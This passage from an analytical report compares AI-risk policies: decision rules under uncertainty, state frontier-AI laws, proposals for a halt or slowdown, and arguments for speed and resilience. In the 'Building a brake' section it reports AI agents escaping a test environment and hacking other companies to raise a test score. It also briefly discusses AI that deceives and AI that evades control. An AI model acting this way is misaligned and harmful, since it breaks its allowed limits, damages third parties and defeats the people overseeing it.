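- Require a year of testing, which halves the risk of extinction but means 5 million deaths that an earlier start would have prevented.
- Ban the system for ten years, by which time researchers will have made it safe, at the price of 50 million deaths.

**Expected value** is the rule behind cost-benefit analysis, and here it means choosing the option with the fewest expected deaths. At a 3% risk, starting immediately leads to 240 million expected deaths (3% of 8 billion). Testing leads to 125 million, of which 120 million come from the remaining 1.5% risk. The next table repeats the calculation for other risks, including the XPT medians for extinction from AI by 2100 and Hubinger's figure.

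| Risk of extinction with an immediate start | Allow | Test | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8 million | 9 million | 50 million |
| 0.38% (superforecasters) | 30 million | 20 million | 50 million |
| 3% (AI experts) | 240 million | 125 million | 50 million |
| 10% (Hubinger) | 800 million | 405 million | 50 million |

The government's best choice is to allow the system if the risk is below about 0.13%, require testing if it is between about 0.13% and 1.1%, and ban it if it is higher. Expected value uses all the information in a forecast, so it is the worst rule to follow if the forecast is a guess.

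Homeland Security News Wire objects that once extinction appears on one side of a calculation, almost any cost on the other becomes tolerable. In this example, that is true if the government also counts people who would otherwise be born in the future, but without them the superforecasters' estimate is too low to justify a ban. If extinction prevented a thousand trillion future lives, the ban would be the best choice at any risk above about one in 11 million. Narayanan and Kapoor compare such reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal happiness is reason enough to believe in God.

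**Discounting tiny probabilities** is a way to avoid Pascal's wager. The government treats any probability below some threshold as zero, so an enormous loss cannot dominate the decision merely because nobody can rule it out. With a threshold of one in 10,000, the government ignores the risk of one in 11 million and lets the company start.

The difficulty is deciding which probability to compare with the threshold. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% covers the period to 2100 and is 38 times the threshold, so the government would count the risk and require testing. Spread over 78 years, the same risk is about 0.005% a year, or half the threshold, so a government that assessed each year's risk separately would always ignore it. Dividing the risk among enough separate causes would also bring each part below the threshold.

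**Maximin** needs no probabilities. The government picks the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Everyone could die if it starts the system now, or if it starts the system after a year of testing, because testing removes only half the risk. The worst case under the ban is 50 million deaths, so a government following maximin would choose the ban, even if the chance of extinction were one in a trillion.

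But the ban has this advantage only because no disasters other than AI were counted. Suppose an engineered plague could kill everyone within the next ten years and superintelligence could stop it. The worst case under the ban is then also extinction. If officials count the plague but assume that the AI would be safe, starting immediately has the least bad worst case, so maximin supports that instead of a ban. If they count both dangers, every option could end in extinction, and maximin can't be used to choose between them. People who use the worst case to argue for stopping or hurrying AI have usually decided in advance which disaster to count.

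**Robustness** means choosing an option that does reasonably well across the whole range of plausible probabilities. One way to do this is to calculate how many more deaths each option would cause than the best option at each level of risk, and then choose the option whose largest gap is smallest. If the risk could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%, the largest gap is 750 million deaths for an immediate start, 355 million for testing and 42 million for the ban, so the ban is the most robust. If the range stops at 1%, the largest gap for testing is 1 million, and testing is the most robust by a wide margin.

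The rule therefore replaces a dispute over the best estimate with one over which estimates are too extreme to include, and Hubinger and Huang would disagree about that too.

Narayanan and Kapoor favor a stricter kind of robustness, in which policies suit a range of estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. Neither testing nor the ban meets this standard in the example, because at zero risk both only delay the cures. The reader who said that uncertainty cuts both ways proposed also requiring that policies do more good than harm if the risk is high, and an immediate start fails that condition. Checking orders for synthetic DNA has a better chance of meeting both conditions, since it would obstruct a poisoner who had never used AI as well as one who relied on it.

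## Policies justified by extreme outcomes

California and New York have both defined AI catastrophe in law. Neither definition depends on a probability of extinction, so legislators who strongly disagree about that probability can vote for the same bill. People who want to halt the development of superintelligence, or race towards it, need much stronger beliefs about the future to justify their policies.

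### Catastrophe as a legal term

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. It covers "frontier models", which take more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, and its strictest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

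- It gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The law's category covers events ranging from a chemical attack that injures 51 people to human extinction. An earlier draft set the threshold at 100 people, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Both thresholds are far below the 800 million deaths in the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of a global catastrophe.

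Large developers must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and follow it. They must report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report dangers. But it sets no minimum for how safe a model must be. The largest penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest company subject to it.

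New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that the amended law shares California's definition of catastrophic risk. The original identified large developers by their spending on computing, but the amended bill, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses revenue, as California does. It is stricter than California's law in that developers have 72 hours to report an incident, repeat violations can cost $3 million, and the largest companies pay for a new state office that oversees them.

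The shared definition excludes many harms. Because the harm must come from one incident, it doesn't cover mass unemployment, discrimination, or a million small frauds that together cost $1 billion. Nor does it cover a gradual handover of power to AI systems, which is one of the two main routes to disempowerment. The definition also excludes falls in share prices and lawful activity by the federal government, so it wouldn't cover a surveillance state built by legal means.

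Two other gaps are less obvious. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so a gang that used AI to plan and direct a $2 billion attack might not qualify. And if an AI system shuts down a power grid in winter by mistake, that seems to fit none of the three descriptions unless the system has also evaded control. Yet AI errors in critical infrastructure were among the events LEAP's forecasters most often had in mind when they thought of AI disasters this large.

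Colorado Politics' opinion piece *Trump AI framework puts ball in Congress's court* (2026) criticizes such laws, warning of a "tangled thicket" of conflicting state rules, and calls for a single federal framework. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who worries about extinction, doubts that the documents these laws require will change much. He notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53 and kept a separate one of its own.

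Even the laws' sponsors think the laws are not enough. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind what they call the three strongest state laws urged AI companies to agree on a slower pace. They wrote that such coordination is probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe caused by the rush to build more capable systems.

### A treaty to stop superintelligence

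The most detailed plan for a halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop anyone from building superintelligence until people know how to do it safely. They think this could take decades.

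The draft would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the amount at which SB 53 begins to apply. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the draft's limit to train, so the ban would have covered it. Runs that use between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than 16 NVIDIA H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025), or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. People could still use existing AI systems.

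The coalition would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence, because better algorithms let developers build more capable models while staying within limits on computing. It would check compliance through inspections, interviews and whistleblowers. It could impose sanctions on countries that refused to join and, if necessary, disrupt their projects.

Scher and colleagues write that many experts see about a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction. They also correctly report that 38% of respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, though the median estimate was 5%. The draft's case for a halt doesn't depend on the exact number. They argue that even 10% is unacceptable, since the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

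Suppose the halt lasted 30 years and delayed cures that would have saved 5 million lives a year. The delay would result in 150 million deaths, the same number as would be expected from a 1.9% chance that all 8 billion people die. A 10% risk would easily justify such a halt if it worked, but the XPT superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% would not, at least if the government counted only people alive today.

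Scher and colleagues concede several other drawbacks. The United States would give up its lead in AI, inspections could leak secrets, industry and investors would lose money, and the controls could help authoritarian governments. They consider these dangers smaller than those of the current AI race.

The main objection to a halt is that it works only if nearly everyone joins. Those proposing it estimate that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A deal between only the United States and China might gain a couple of years before developers elsewhere caught up. The proponents admit that governments lack the political will for a global agreement, and that further progress in AI could make one harder to enforce.

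In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would ban superintelligence permanently. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that it would cover systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance, as well as any that could dominate people. The treaty would end once superintelligence could be built safely, but the ban would remain in force. Supporters of the ban must therefore believe that superintelligence can never be made safe enough, or that no cure or economic boom would be worth the remaining risk.

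### Building a brake

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Willison counted 1,324 signatures by early August, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

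The open letter from frontier lab employees begins with the good extreme, a "dramatically better future", as quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. It then warns that companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, which could speed up progress by an amount that is hard to predict. Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories wanted governments to be able to slow AI down if necessary, but didn't ask for an immediate slowdown.

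This would require giving up far less than a halt would. Developing methods to check how other countries use their chips would take money and diplomacy, but it would not delay any cures. Someone who put the chance of ever needing a slowdown at 5% could sensibly support the letter, just as people buy fire extinguishers without expecting a fire. But the signatories left open who would decide when to begin a slowdown, and on what evidence.

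The companies can't easily slow down by themselves. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma in game theory. Each company might prefer that they all slow down rather than all race. But a company gains by racing if the others slow down, and it loses by holding back if they race. Racing is therefore the better choice for each company whatever the others do, unless an outside change, such as a new law, alters the payoffs.

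### Amodei's plan to slow down without stopping

Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mostly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. Second, Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like those in the OpenAI incident, but more capable, could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

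Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study these problems directly. He believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In Bostrom's timing model, the rate at which delay makes AI safer determines how long to wait. Amodei's estimate of that rate is also a judgment not based on measurements.

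At the end of November he proposed five principles for a federal law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes them in detail:

1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or use it internally, without waiting for its release.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and regulators could block training, internal use or release.
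3. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's.
4. A much more capable model could not help build the next frontier models for an initial 60 to 90 days, except in safety work.
5. Regulators would stop companies from going beyond certain levels of capability until safety had improved to match.

The rules would apply only to frontier companies. Amodei prefers limits on capability to the treaty's limits on computing, but he does not specify what the capability limits should be. He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws.

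In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The company has delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, he considers that a substantial delay because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

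Amodei's plan gives no probability of disaster, even though Representative Ro Khanna had publicly asked for his p(doom) in September, as The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) reports. He previously put the chance that something goes catastrophically wrong for civilization at 10–25%, according to Scher and colleagues. He now objects to treating AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how companies build AI and how societies govern it. That is a good reason to give one probability with his proposed law and another without it, so that people could judge how much the plan would reduce the risk.

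Khanna wants a ban on AI that improves itself. Mowshowitz supports much of the plan but finds no explanation of why Amodei thinks superintelligence can be built safely, or how Amodei would notice if it couldn't. He also points out that the worry about authoritarian states is a reason to oppose an American pause but not one that includes China. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that everyone joined.

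OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published their own proposal on the same day, calling for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes compared with people. They warned that people might be unable to control a system far beyond their understanding, even if it were perfectly aligned, meaning that it had the goals its makers intended. If they are right, progress in alignment wouldn't be enough to justify lifting the limits.

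The best-known objection from the other side comes from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI who co-chairs the president's science and technology council. He calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", in which large companies shape rules to keep out their rivals. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his argument that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while makers of small custom models can't. This is a serious problem for many kinds of regulation, but Amodei's rules would exempt smaller companies. The rules could still protect the incumbents from new competition, because they would mainly burden companies about to join the leaders.

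### The case for speed

Many supporters of faster development argue from the harm people suffer while waiting for better technology. Amodei makes this point too, although he wants to slow down. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

If advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of the world's 170,000 daily deaths, each month of delay would result in about 510,000 more deaths. A one-in-16,000 chance of human extinction would cause about as many deaths on average. A month's delay that made AI no safer would therefore be a terrible policy. But if the risk of extinction were 1%, delaying AI by a month for safety work would be justified even if the work removed only a hundredth of that risk.

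These figures may also exaggerate the harm a slowdown would do. The Colorado Politics piece says that AI already does in months drug discovery work that used to take years. If so, researchers could keep finding drugs with existing models while companies waited to build stronger ones. Many LEAP forecasters also noted that new drugs would do little for people who can't get treatment.

The economic cost of delaying AI depends on how much AI would raise growth. Suppose it would raise US growth from 2.5% a year to 3.5%, the economists' median forecast for the late 2040s after rapid progress. A one-year delay would then leave output about 1% lower in every later year, which is roughly $800 per American at today's level of output. If AI would instead raise growth to 10%, the loss would be almost 7%, or about $5,800 each. Losses this large are a good reason to reject rules that delay AI without any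 benefit. But Americans would still be richer than they are now even after the larger loss, and they could never recover from extinction.

The US administration puts more weight on competition with China. On 29 September 2026 President Trump said that "whoever wins super intelligence wins" and that there would probably be no second place, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a sympathetic article, quotes Sacks's argument against mandatory testing before release. He compares it to the approval of drugs and aircraft, which can take years, and predicts that China would win if American companies had to wait for such approval. He accepts that loss of control is a legitimate worry, but says there is no evidence for the level of alarm.

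The administration accepts some safeguards. Trump and the leaders of several large technology companies signed a voluntary accord that day. The companies promised internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord leaves open the possibility of turning the companies' promises into law.

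If China were six months behind the United States, as Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025, one wait of 60 to 90 days would use up a third to a half of the American lead. Several waits in a row could use up all of it, unless the United States also slowed China down. Amodei therefore supports three bills that would tighten controls on exports of advanced chips and other technology. He and Sacks both want the United States to stay ahead, but Amodei would give up some of the lead for safety.

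The claim that there is no second place is close to what Amadori and colleagues call the dominance doctrine. On this view, superintelligence will arrive soon, give its first owner overwhelming military power, and obey that owner. In their taxonomy, the last belief separates this doctrine from the expectation that humanity will lose control. Trump called the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax" two weeks before he spoke of winning. The two statements are consistent only if a machine that can defeat every rival country will still take orders, because otherwise the country that builds it first also loses.

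If AI is closer to an ordinary technology, the race matters much less. A country in second place would lose sales and some military strength, but it could catch up, as countries have with many earlier inventions. The danger of falling behind is therefore a strong argument for speed only to people who already expect extreme outcomes from AI.

Trump and Sacks also seem to disagree about why AI companies want regulation. Trump asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for rules that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". Sacks thinks these leaders want rules because their companies can afford to comply and their competitors can't. The same rules could hardly bankrupt these companies and also give them an advantage. Either way, a company's motive for issuing a warning doesn't show whether the warning is correct.

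### Strengthening society instead

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, want to reform institutions, and they reject both plans built around superintelligence and a defense of the status quo. They expect AI to be transformative and to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research, but they don't assume that this would lead to superintelligence. They favor institutional reform because they argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how quickly people and organizations change than on what AI can do. They call society's resilience the most neglected defense against AI's risks.

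Resilience here means that society can withstand and recover from an attack or accident. For example, fewer people would die after a cyberattack if hospitals could still treat patients. Like checks on orders for synthetic DNA, resilience measures can be justified without an estimate of p(doom), and they would be useful even if predictions about AI proved false.

The position is weakest if AI systems can escape control and outthink the people defending against them. A society that has prepared for stolen passwords and engineered flu may be unable to stop the unforeseen methods that Soares expects a superintelligence to use. Resilience also takes time to build. After the Hugging Face incident, Altman said that companies might have to slow AI development to give society time to "harden" against new capabilities, according to Axios.

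Narayanan and Kapoor also think the focus on extinction is harmful. In the October 2026 preface to *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they describe p(doom) culture as "actively counterproductive" to a broader idea of safety. Critics who share this complaint often say that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and false information.

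Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe distract people from AI's present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Different groups read news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its present harms, or about its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. In all groups, people were much more concerned about present harms than about extinction.

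These experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't crowd out the public's other worries, but weaker evidence about governments. A person can worry about one risk without worrying less about another, whereas a legislature has limited time and a research agency has a fixed budget. Months of debate about superintelligence could delay a bill on discrimination even if every voter still cared about both. The experiments also measured concern, which doesn't always lead people to support a particular law.

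### Which beliefs each policy needs

One way to compare these policies is to use the three doctrines that Amadori and colleagues describe, which correspond to three possible worlds: gradual replacement of human work, dominance by whoever builds superintelligence first, and loss of control. The table shows whether each policy would probably do more good than harm from an American government's point of view.

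Counting the worlds in which a policy does well isn't enough to choose one, because some mistakes are much worse than others. Fast development with few rules does well in two of the three worlds but could end in extinction in the third. An unnecessary halt would lead to many deaths and large financial losses, but a later government could lift it. If safety plans and incident reports turned out to be unnecessary, the main loss would be the time spent on paperwork. These measures and protections against misuse are reasonable in all three worlds, though they would be unlikely to stop a superintelligence that had already escaped.

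| Policy | Gradual replacement | Dominance | Loss of control | Holds up under |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plans and incident reports (SB 53, RAISE) | Yes | Yes | Yes, but too weak alone | All three |
| Resilience, such as DNA order checks | Yes | Yes | Yes, but too weak alone | All three |
| Outside tests, with power to block a model | Yes, against misuse | Only if quick | Yes | All three, if quick |
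| Tools for an agreed slowdown | Little use | Yes | Yes | Two |
| Export controls on chips | Little use | Yes | Yes, if the time goes to safety | Two |
| Fast development with few rules | Mostly | Yes | No | Two |
| A 60–90 day wait before a model helps build its successor | No | Only with a long enough lead | Yes | One or two |
| International halt until superintelligence is safe | No | Only if rivals can't cheat | Yes | One or two |
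| Permanent ban on superintelligence | No | Only if rivals can't cheat | Only if it can never be made safe | Two at most |
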